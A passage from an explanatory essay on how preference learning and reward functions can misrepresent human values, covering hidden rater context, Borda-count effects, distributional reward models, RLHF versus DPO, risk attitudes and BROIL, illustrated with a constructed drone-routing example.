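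The noise is therefore not always enough to make the route with the higher average value win. If rescues made up 30% of missions, the long route would win 51% of comparisons, although it would be worth 0.7 on average and the short route 3.0. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) describe the same situation in *The Sign Estimator*, with people in place of missions. In their example, 70% of users mildly favour an option and 30% strongly oppose it, and the standard fit picks that option however strong the opposition becomes. They also prove that, for normally distributed data, the standard fit weights each user by the variance of that user's answers, so it gives less weight to users who are surer of what they want.

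Relying on noise is also fragile because it requires raters to make a particular kind of error. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula follows if raters perceive each option's utility plus a random error from the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-shaped curve. If raters instead press the wrong button 10% of the time whatever the mission, the long route wins 58% of comparisons and the errors contain no information about the stakes.

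More careful raters can make the result worse. Once β exceeds ln 5 (about 1.61), raters misjudge fewer than one survey in six and the long route wins again. Quality control can have the same effect. If five raters with β = 1 judge each flight, all knowing its mission, and the developer records only the majority's answer, the long route wins 53% of the recorded comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent systems reduce judgements to majority labels and treat disagreement as noise.

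### The Borda count

With two options, the reward model ranks first whichever wins more comparisons. With more options, it has to combine the pairwise results. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when context is hidden, a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks options by their *Borda count*, a score from a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

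The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score. The proof is short. At the best fit, raising or lowering the reward of option a must bring no further improvement, which happens only when

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a over b)

Both sums run over the other options b, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if a is compared once with each of them, and the right side is the number a actually wins on average. Options with more wins therefore need higher rewards. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry were among those who later rediscovered it. Earlier versions assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was correct.

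When raters make no errors, an option's Borda count is also its percentile rank within each context, averaged across contexts. The short route ranks first on a rescue whether it is worth 10 or 10,000 there, so its Borda count is the same in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which this ranking matches the ranking by average utility. In each context, an option's utility deviates from its average across contexts. If these deviations are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, the two rankings agree, apart from some unusual distributions. The drone example violates this condition because the mission changes the short route's value by 10 and the long route's by only 1, in the opposite direction.

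Aouad and colleagues instead assume that utilities vary symmetrically around their averages, in which case the majority prefers whichever of two options has the higher average. The drone's raters don't meet this condition either, because a few of them strongly prefer one option while many slightly prefer the other.

To see what happens with three options, add a pointless detour to the short route. The new route is worth 9 on a rescue and −1 on a survey, so the short route always beats it. With noise-free raters, the results are:

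| Route | Average value | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.0 | 40% against long, 100% against detour | 70% |
| Long | 0.6 | 60% against short, 60% against detour | 60% |
| Detour | 3.0 | 0% against short, 40% against long | 20% |

The reward model ranks the long route above the detour, so if the short route were closed, a drone using the model would take the long route and earn 0.6 instead of 3.0.

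Adding a route that nobody would choose has also moved the short route from last to first in the table. The short route still wins 40% of its comparisons with the long route, but the fitted model now predicts that it wins 58%. If the developer had instead added a slightly worse copy of the long route, the long route would have scored 80% and the short route 40%. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models readily generate such near-copies by paraphrasing the same answer.

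Borda counts also favour compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0, and the third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. If readers make no errors and decide ties at random, medium summaries have a Borda count of 67% and the others 42% each. With Boltzmann noise, medium summaries still win, but by only half a percentage point. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this effect may help explain why chatbots feel like "the safe average". That is plausible, though developers also train for caution directly.

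### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning* as a way to detect hidden context. The model outputs a distribution of scores for each option. In one version, it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts choices by

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Another version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of evenly spaced scores. The spread in each option's scores represents hidden context, so it needn't shrink as data accumulate. The statistic r² is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the options' means. A lower r² indicates that hidden context matters more.

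The researchers tested the method in 2023 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, merged without labels showing which quality each comparison judged. They gave each reward model pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

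| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

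The cautious versions score each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution. A harmful but helpful answer pleases raters who follow one instruction but not those who follow the other, so its distribution is wide and its 1st percentile is low.

The method detected the mixture of objectives. In the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The method made harmful answers less likely to score higher only with the added caution. When judged by their average scores, both distributional models scored harmful answers higher more often than the standard model did. The experiment compared only scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

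The method can't help in the drone example, which has only one pair of routes to compare. In the mean-and-spread version, if the short route wins 40% of comparisons, the long route has the higher mean, but the difference in means could be small with a small spread or large with a large spread. In the categorical version, the same 40% is consistent with either route being worth more on average.

### Different people or different occasions

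The drone's 60:40 split could also have come from raters with fixed and conflicting tastes, where 60% prefer the long route on every mission and 40% prefer the short one. An anonymous record of their answers would look the same as one from raters who agree with one another but change their preference with the mission. A distributional model would give the same spread for both.

The remedy depends on why the judgements differ. If they vary with the mission, giving the mission to both the reward model and the drone raises the value from at most 4.0 to 4.6. If people disagree with each other, adding the mission to the data changes nothing, and someone has to either decide whose wishes count or give different people different drones.

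A developer can tell the cases apart by collecting answers in linked pairs. One test asks the same rater about two flights with independently drawn missions, and the other asks two raters about the same flight. In this constructed example, the agreement rates would be:

| Source of the 60:40 split | Same rater, two flights | Two raters, same flight |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting tastes | 100% | 52% |
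| Different missions | 52% | 100% |
| Pure carelessness | 52% | 52% |

Real data will mix all three, and a rater's two flights might share a mission if they came on the same day. Still, the test needs only an anonymous rater number and a flight number. Shirali and colleagues use the first kind of link, pairs of answers by the same person, to improve DPO. They estimate from these pairs how much rewards vary between people, then correct the predicted choice probabilities. They prove that, without any information about the raters, no method in a very broad class can consistently estimate this variation.

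### How far below the best average?

Gölz and colleagues measure the shortfall by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the Boltzmann model with the same β. Even with unlimited data, no method that receives one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

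(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

in the worst case over large sets of options. At β = 10, which corresponds to the drone's noisy raters after dividing all values by 10, this is about 5.

The proof uses a population in which a small minority values one special option at 1 and every other option at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and each of the others at a small positive amount. With the right group sizes, every option wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the data don't distinguish the special option from the rest, even though its average utility is much higher.

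*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats in more than half of comparisons, without using scores. RLHF does worse. If the policy can move any distance from the reference policy, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows at least linearly with β and at most quadratically, with an upper bound of 25 at β = 10. If the policy must stay close to the reference, the distortion can grow exponentially.

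The exponential case arises when the policy chooses mainly between two answers, but raters mostly compare each of them with a third that the policy rarely produces. The reward model fits those frequent comparisons at the expense of the rare direct comparisons between the two. This requires the comparison data to differ greatly from what the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do as badly when the data match the reference policy's output.

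Nash learning would not correct the drone's choice if raters were noise-free, because the long route wins 60% of comparisons and the method would always choose it. The ratio is 4.0/0.6, or about 6.7. The bound allows this because noise-free raters correspond to an infinite β. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) adds that Nash learning's guarantee applies to the whole population but not to its subgroups.

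Experiments with mixed raters show smaller losses than the worst cases. Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's data with three artificial types of rater, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The standard reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO did so on 67.4%. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%.

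Using only unanimous labels works because, in the Boltzmann model, the raters' odds of choosing one option over the other multiply. If a rescue rater and a survey rater both judged the drone's routes, they would be e^10 × e^−1 = e^9 times as likely to agree on the short route as on the long one. The exponent, 9, is the sum of their preference gaps. Without noise, these two raters would never agree, so the method would have no data.

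Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people by giving a language model, GPT-4o-mini, summaries of real survey interviews. The standard fit, which minimises log loss, ranked about 13% of 43,834 answer pairs differently from the population's average utility. Their method, which minimises the number of comparisons the reward model gets wrong, reduced this to under 8%. Its guarantee depends on the symmetry condition, which the simulated population did not satisfy. In the drone example, their method would follow the majority.

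### RLHF and DPO under misspecification

The choice between RLHF and DPO matters when a model is too limited to express the right answer. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare them with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, scoring each policy by its true reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
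|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can express the best policy** | Both find the best policy | DPO finds it, RLHF may not |
| **Policy model cannot** | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either may do better |

RLHF loses information if the reward model is too simple, and DPO avoids this by not fitting a separate reward model. But when only the policy model is too simple, RLHF has the advantage, because it optimizes the true reward over the policies that the model can represent. DPO instead fits the policy to the comparisons, and the policy that fits them best may be a different one. This happened in the earlier example where DPO ranked the best of three responses last.

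Online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes, can't always close that gap. If both models are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. With finite data, RLHF can need far fewer comparisons than DPO when the reward depends on only a few of many features.

It isn't obvious which limitation is more common. Shi and colleagues note that developers have used reward models much smaller than the policy (in one case, 6 billion parameters against 175 billion), which would favour DPO. They also cite arguments that the best policy is often harder to represent than the reward, which would favour RLHF.

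All of these results assume that one true reward generated the comparisons, so they do not cover hidden context. With noise-free raters, the drone's reward model and its policy both learn to prefer the long route, and changing the training method doesn't help. Both have enough capacity to succeed, since the reward model can express any gap between two routes and the policy can fly any mixture of them.

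### Is average preference an acceptable target?

One defence of preference optimisation is that a system serving many people should aim for the average. Shirali and colleagues argue mathematically for averaging rewards by showing that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on each person's zero point, which comparisons can't reveal. They choose the plain average because unequal weights would need special justification.

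This supports maximising average utility, which the standard methods do not do. The Borda count needs a separate defence, and a reasonable one is that it counts people's judgements equally and favours options that most people find acceptable. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous. It is also hard to say whether one person's 10 means the same as another's.

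The argument is much stronger for disagreements between people than for variation between occasions. The raters all agree that the drone should take the short route in a rescue, and the people responsible value a successful rescue ten times as much as a successful survey, so giving rescues more weight would not override anyone.

Even between people, equal votes can seem unfair when some clearly have more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves the majority a little reading but keeps some students from learning how they could afford college.

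A fair vote also shouldn't depend on which options the developer compared most often. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for groups of respondents to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 20% of the questions, some change in how often each option was compared would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 questions, such a change would also alter the winner. These changes were deliberately chosen, so an arbitrary dataset would probably alter fewer rankings.

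Raters can also manipulate the result. Suppose the disagreement in the three-route example is between people, and the 60% who favour the long route falsely claim to prefer the detour to the short route. The short route's Borda count falls from 70% to 40%, and the long route wins with 60%.

In practice, these differences may be small. In the two experiments with mixed raters, the standard reward model agreed with average utility on almost 90% of pairs. That may be good enough for everyday questions about style, where little depends on the answer. But an agreement rate weights every pair equally, as the reward model does, so it doesn't measure how much is lost when the model is wrong. For example, a drone that always flies long makes the right choice on 60% of missions but loses 87% of the value.

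## Can a reward function state how much risk is acceptable?

A designer can always write a reward function that favors the right choice in one gamble with known odds, but it may favor the wrong one when the odds change, because rewards for single steps usually can't represent an attitude to risk. The drone's value table avoided this problem because each route's value included the chance of losing the drone.

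### Measuring an attitude to risk

In a separate made-up example, a fast route is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and a slow route is always worth 8. The fast route averages 9, so a *risk-neutral* person, who cares only about the average, takes it.

A common way to describe a more cautious person is *exponential utility*:

u(x) = 1 − exp(−αx)

The person picks the option with the highest average utility. Each extra unit of x adds less utility than the one before, and a larger α makes this effect stronger. To compare a gamble with a sure amount, we convert it to its *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that the person would find exactly as good:

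CE = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)]

Here X is the gamble's uncertain result and E is the average. The fast route has a certainty equivalent of about 8.74 when α = 0.05, so the person takes it, and about 4.49 when α = 0.5, so the person refuses it. When α is small, the certainty equivalent is close to the average minus α/2 times the variance. The variance term is the same kind of penalty that distinguished the courier firm from the clinic in the parcel example.

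*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 25%. On the fast route, these are the 10% of flights that earn nothing and another 15% that earn 10:

(0.10 × 0 + 0.15 × 10) / 0.25 = 6

Someone who judges by this number also refuses the gamble.

| How the person values the fast route | 10% chance of nothing | 2% chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 9.00 | 9.80 |
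| Exponential, α = 0.05 | 8.74 | 9.74 |
| Exponential, α = 0.5 | 4.49 | 7.25 |
| Average of the worst 25% | 6.00 | 9.20 |

The right attitude to risk can depend on context. An operator with a hundred drones might have an α of 0.05, and a rescue team with one drone might have an α of 0.5. Suppose that 60% of recorded flights were for the operator and 40% for the rescue team, but the client isn't recorded. The fast route appears in 60% of the record, so a reward fitted to it favours the fast route. If we take certainty equivalents as the true values, always flying fast is worth 7.04 on average, always flying slow 8, and choosing by client 8.45. Following the fitted reward therefore loses 1.41 per flight compared with choosing by client, even though both clients value the outcomes identically.

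### Is it the person's values or their attitude to risk?

Someone who refuses the fast route could be risk averse, with an α of 0.5. But a risk-neutral person who valued the slow route at 9.5, perhaps because it is quieter, would refuse it too. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes risk neutrality, so it would choose the second explanation.

The two explanations predict different choices once a better drone cuts the chance of getting nothing to 2%. The fast route now averages 9.8, so the risk-neutral person takes it, but the risk-averse person values it at only 7.25 and still refuses. A drone that had inferred a value of 9.5 for the slow route would start taking gambles that its risk-averse owner rejects.

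One more observation doesn't settle the question in general, however, because a risk-neutral person who valued the slow route at 9.9 would refuse both gambles. If we vary only the chance of failure, we learn only the chance at which the person switches. The person with α = 0.5 switches at about 1.2%, but so does a risk-neutral person who values the slow route at 9.88. Someone who judges by the worst 25% of outcomes switches at 5%, as does the risk-neutral person who values the slow route at 9.5.

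Varying the size of the prize does separate them. If the prize for the fast route is 40 instead of 10, the risk-neutral person with a value of 9.88 takes it whenever the chance of success is above 25%, while the person with α = 0.5 still requires about 98%. This test works only if the developer knows that 40 is four times as much as 10, for example because both numbers count parcels.

### What a reward for single steps can express

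Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, worked out when a single reward function can express a task. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, and require the reward to produce the same ranking. They require this because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

It is almost always easy to meet the weaker requirement that a reward function make a particular policy the best one. If a designer already knows which action is right in each state, a reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for all others is enough. Valuing the slow route at 9.5 also produces the right choice today, but for a reason that will no longer hold when the drone improves.

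For risk, the question is whether a new reward could build in the caution. A trajectory's *return* G is the discounted sum of its rewards. A risk-averse person maximises the average of f(G), where f is a curve that flattens as G grows, such as exponential utility. A designer would like a second reward whose return equals f(G). Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount rate γ is at least 0.5, and two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then their returns satisfy

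G₁ = b × G₂ + a, with b > 0

Only the scale and the zero point can change, so f can't bend. This rules out exponential, logarithmic and quadratic utility.

The proof relies on the fact that a return adds up the reward for each kind of step multiplied by how often that step occurs, with later occurrences counting less. When γ is at least 0.5, a trajectory made up of only two kinds of step can divide the total weight between them in any proportion, much as a string of binary digits can produce any number between 0 and 1. Both returns must therefore change linearly as that proportion changes. Repeating this argument for every pair of step kinds shows that the two returns are equal up to scale and zero point.

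Suppose there is no discounting and a success gives a reward of 10. For a risk-averse person, a second success should add less value than the first, but a reward that depends only on the current step is the same for both.

An ordinary reward also always has a best policy that depends only on the current state, while a risk-averse person's choice may depend on what happened earlier. With logarithmic utility, someone who has earned 1 refuses the fast route, and someone who has earned 10 takes it. With exponential utility, past earnings don't affect the choice, but discounting does. If α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the person refuses the gamble the first twelve times it comes up and then always takes it, because by then the discounted stakes are small.

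A single reward is similarly limited when a task has several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that it can express a ranking of policies based on their average returns under several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. This excludes maximising the lowest return, apart from degenerate cases such as one objective always having the lowest. It also excludes rules such as "lose at most 1% of the drones, and subject to that, map as much as possible". A penalty for each lost drone isn't equivalent, because enough extra mapping can always outweigh it.

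### What a larger state can repair

One reply is to add the running total of rewards to the state. At each step, the designer can then pay

f(total after the step) − f(total before the step)

Over an undiscounted episode, these rewards add up to f(final total) minus a constant. A system that maximises this sum on average therefore has exactly the attitude to risk that f describes.

Skalse and Abate concede something close to this for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. In these environments, a reward can transform the return in any way. They object that writing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments. This objection seems weaker against the running total, which a drone can compute in any environment. They also mention *reward machines*, which add a small automaton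 to the reward to track what has happened.

CVaR is harder to handle. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a formula that, for the worst fraction q of outcomes, amounts to

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − (1/q) × E[max(0, σ − X)] }

For any fixed threshold σ, this is an ordinary utility that penalises falling short of σ, and the running total can handle it. For the worst 25% of outcomes on the fast route, the best threshold is 10, which gives 10 − 4 × 1 = 6, as before. But the best threshold depends on the policy and the environment, so the designer has to search for it.

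Some preferences can't be expressed by any reward function. Suppose a drone can supply only one of two villages, and the people responsible want to maximise the smaller of the two villages' average supplies, so they prefer tossing a coin to always choosing the same village. Under any reward function, the average reward for the coin toss lies halfway between the average rewards for the two flights, so it can't be higher than both. Adding more to the state doesn't help, because the preference breaks an axiom that Bowling and colleagues showed a reward requires, which is that mixing the same third option into two others shouldn't change which is better.

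People's ordinary choices can break this axiom too. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, discuss a classic example from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that

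0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million)

and the second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both, however cautious it is. Whether a machine should reproduce this pattern or treat it as a mistake is a separate question.

Some safety rules, such as "always be able to get back to base", also concern what could happen rather than what does happen. Skalse and Abate show that a designer can write a reward for such a rule in any one known environment, but that no single reward expresses the rule in all environments, except in trivial cases. They note that researchers have built specialised algorithms for many of the tasks that ordinary rewards can't express.

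### The crash rates behind driving rewards

If the only question is how often a particular accident may happen, an ordinary reward can answer it through the size of the penalty. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed a way to read that answer from a reward. They compare three trips: the car stays parked, it arrives safely, or it crashes halfway. The reward is indifferent between parking and driving when the probability p of arriving safely satisfies

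G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

In a hypothetical example, parking scores 0, a safe 10-kilometre trip scores 10, and a crash scores −90. Driving and parking then have equal expected reward when the probability of a safe trip is p = 0.9, or nine safe trips for every crash. A system that maximises this reward would drive rather than park even if it crashed every 95 kilometres. To require a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set the penalty at about 1,000,000, or 100,000 times the reward for a safe trip.

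Knox and colleagues could apply the test to nine published driving rewards. Seven of them scored a trip that ended in a crash higher than staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable.

The human figures are rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real road safety is the wrong standard. But the gap is so large that better estimates would hardly change the conclusion. The way researchers chose the numbers may partly explain the gap. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily, so they probably set the crash penalty based more on what helped training than on how much risk was acceptable.

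One practical reason to use a small crash penalty is that, if the penalty is too large, a car that is still learning may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true penalty in the official reward and training with a smaller one that grows to the true value as the car gets better. They also note that the interests a driving reward should serve differ between regions and vehicles, so one penalty may not suit every context.

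### Learning a person's attitude to risk

A developer who doesn't know the acceptable risk could try to infer it from behaviour. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, assume that people judge uncertain costs by a *coherent risk measure*. This is any rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number and meets four conditions:

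- An option that never costs more than another is never riskier.
- Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount.
- Multiplying all the costs by a positive number multiplies the risk by it.
- Combining two costs is never riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR meets all four conditions. Exponential utility fails the third, which can give strange results when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. The person with α = 0.05 prefers a 90% chance of 10 to a sure 8. When both payoffs are ten times larger, the same person takes the sure 80, because they value a 90% chance of 100 at only 44.9.

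Every coherent risk measure is equivalent to taking the worst average over some set of probability distributions. For example, the worst half of outcomes on the fast route averages 8, which is also the average over all outcomes if the chance of failure is 20% instead of 10%. Singh and colleagues infer this set, which they call the *risk envelope*. If the costs are known, each observed choice rules out some candidate distributions, and their algorithm identifies these by solving a linear program. If the costs are also unknown, the data constrain only products of cost weights and probabilities, and the two can be separated only approximately. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the estimated cost weights still clustered near the true ones.

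They tested a version for longer tasks on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person followed another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead randomly accelerated, braked or carried on, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The drivers knew the possible actions but not their probabilities. For each driver, the researchers fitted the model to one minute of driving and tested it on another.

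The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than risk-neutral IRL for all ten drivers, with error 2.6% to 22% lower (11% on average). The improvement was largest for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back and smallest for one who stayed about three car lengths back and seemed close to risk neutral. Both models inferred similar cost weights for the most cautious driver, which suggests that the risk measure itself produced the improvement.

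The risk-sensitive model is more flexible because it includes risk neutrality as a special case, but this alone doesn't explain its better predictions, since the test used new driving data. Whether the model measured attitudes to risk is less clear. For the cautious driver, it inferred probabilities of braking between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true figure was 0.3. A driver who feared a collision would behave this way, but so would one who overestimated how often the car ahead braked.

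The difference affects how a car should act on the driver's behalf. It should probably be cautious if the driver is cautious, but if the driver misjudged the odds, it should use the correct ones. Telling drivers the probabilities would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also gave everyone the same task, so it doesn't show whether a driver's attitude to risk would carry over to another task, such as driving to a hospital.

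### When the reward itself is uncertain

Risk in outcomes is different from uncertainty about the reward. On the fast route, everyone may agree that success is worth 10 and failure 0 without knowing which will happen. With Worlds A and B in the original drone example, we know the mix of missions but not the value of a rescue or a survey. More information about what people want could remove the uncertainty about the reward, but not the risk in outcomes.

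The method of Brown and colleagues, called BROIL, deals with uncertainty about the reward. It starts from a probability distribution over possible rewards R, which can come from demonstrations or earlier knowledge, and looks for the policy π that maximises

λ × E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[ψ(π, R)]

Here ψ(π, R) is the policy's average return if R is the true reward. The user sets λ between 0, where only the worst cases count, and 1, where only the average over possible rewards does. For small problems with known dynamics, a linear program finds the best policy efficiently.

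Suppose the drone assigns equal probability to Worlds A and B and has no information about its mission in flight. Always flying long is worth 0.6 in A and 6.0 in B, an average of 3.3. Flying short 60% of the time is worth 2.64 in both worlds. With CVaR set to the worst 5% of cases, BROIL selects the policy of always flying long if λ is above about 0.76, and otherwise the policy of flying short 60% of the time. A fairly cautious user accepts an average 0.66 lower in order to raise the worst case from 0.6 to 2.64.

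BROIL can also measure ψ relative to the demonstrator's return. With λ at 0, the drone then flies short only 40% of the time, because the pilots did better in World B and the method limits how far the drone falls behind them in either world. The drone's behavior therefore depends on the user's choice of baseline as well as λ.

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two small simulated problems. In the first, a factory decides whether to replace parts in ageing machines. Leaving a machine alone is cheaper on average but might be very costly. The risk-neutral policy never replaced anything. At λ = 0, the policy sometimes replaced parts in middle-aged machines and always did so in the oldest. Intermediate values of λ lowered the average return slightly and greatly improved the return in the worst 1% of cases.

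In the second problem, a single demonstration in a grid suggested that red squares were undesirable, but not how undesirable. The risk-neutral policy took a short cut through them. The version that measured its performance against the demonstrator's avoided them entirely at λ = 0 and crossed them more readily as λ rose. It also beat two earlier methods on average and in the worst cases. However, the researchers scored every method on the reward distribution that BROIL had used for planning, so the result shows that BROIL optimises its objective well, but not that the distribution was right.

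BROIL averages over outcomes before it applies CVaR, so it is not risk-averse about them. If the rewards are known, it chooses the fast route (an average of 9 against 8) at every setting of λ. A user who set λ to 0 to protect a team's only drone would get no protection from it.

BROIL's caution also depends on the drone representing its uncertainty about the reward. As the original flight record grew, Bayesian IRL would assign more and more probability to a reward that favours the long route by about 0.41. With enough flights, almost no uncertainty would remain for BROIL to guard against, and the drone would always take the long route, even at λ = 0.

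### Should an AI agent share its user's attitude to risk?

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that AI agents, which act with little supervision, generally need to match their users' attitudes to risk. In one example, Nate and Kate agree that a popular restaurant is more than twice as good as a mediocre one, and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only their shared values and estimates would have to make the same choice for both, so it would disappoint one of them.

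A risk-neutral assistant would also see no difference between a fair coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 and one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001, because both have the same average payoff. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite decades of experiments showing that most people are at least somewhat risk averse in most situations, so a risk-neutral assistant would often act in ways its users wouldn't approve of.

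Risk neutrality does make sense for decisions repeated many times. If an operator sends 100 independent flights down the fast route, the chance of earning less than on the slow route is below one in a thousand. An agent that applied the operator's caution about a single flight to all 100 would earn about 100 less over the series. So even for one user, the agent needs to know whether each choice stands alone or is one of many.

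A larger difficulty is that people's attitudes to risk may not be stable enough to copy. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that different methods of measuring these attitudes give inconsistent results, and that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. They conclude that the project isn't hopeless and that some methods are much better than others. But if a person seems cautious in a questionnaire and reckless in real life, the instruction to fit the user's attitude leaves open which of the two to fit, and averaging them may suit neither situation.

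Other people may also bear the risk. A user who accepts a 10% chance of losing a drone may be entitled to take that chance over an empty field, but not over a crowd. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between *proxy agents*, which copy the user's attitude to risk, and *off-the-shelf tools*, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. They draw a comparison with human professions, in which a personal assistant mostly follows the client's wishes but a lawyer must also obey professional rules. A reasonable compromise is to follow the user's attitude when the user bears most of the risk, and to set firmer limits as more of it falls on others.

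A developer also needs to know an agent's existing attitude to risk. Researchers have begun to measure this in language models, often with choices between lotteries. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) gives a model pairs of options with stated outcomes and probabilities, and also investigates how to change the model's attitude. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates a model's perception of risk in a situation from its decision. It measures how strongly the decision responds as perceived risk rises, and the general bias in the pattern of decisions. Separating perception from decision addresses the ambiguity in the driving experiment, where fear of a collision and a wrong estimate of the odds looked the same.

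A model with a consistent attitude to risk could still be bad at reproducing someone else's. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared people's lottery choices with those of two language models simulating them. Both models were further from the human answers in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the language the participants used in daily life. The language of a conversation could therefore change how much risk an agent takes on a user's behalf, even when the user's wishes stay the same.

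## How much harm does the error do once a system optimises the wrong objective?

The harm depends on how far optimisation moves a system away from the behaviour in its data, and on whether the objective correctly ranks the options the system moves between. In the constructed drone example, the fitted reward favours the long route by only 0.41. A drone that samples its routes from this reward earns 1.96 per flight, but one that maximises it earns 0.6.

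### From sampling to maximising

We can see what happens in between by multiplying the fitted reward by a number k, the *optimisation pressure*, before converting it into probabilities. The odds of a long flight are then 1.5ᵏ to 1. At k = 0 the drone picks a route at random, at k = 1 it picks routes with the probabilities given by the fitted reward, and as k grows the probability that it takes the long route approaches 1. The first column of values below is for this drone, and the other two each change one feature of the example.

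| Optimisation pressure k | Raters never err | Raters err (β = 1) | Raters never err, third route added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | −1.80 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.51 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 2.71 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 3.23 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 3.73 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 4.00 | 0.60 |

In the second column, the raters' mistakes produce a fitted gap of 0.25 in favour of the short route. The size of the gap is badly wrong but its sign is right, so each increase in optimisation helps.

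The third column adds a route through power lines. It is worth −10 on every mission, and its fitted reward is 3 lower than the short route's. Optimisation first steers the drone away from the power lines, which raises the value to a peak of about 1.77 near k = 1.3. After that, more optimisation pressure mainly replaces short flights with long ones, and the value falls. The average fitted reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the system was steadily improving.

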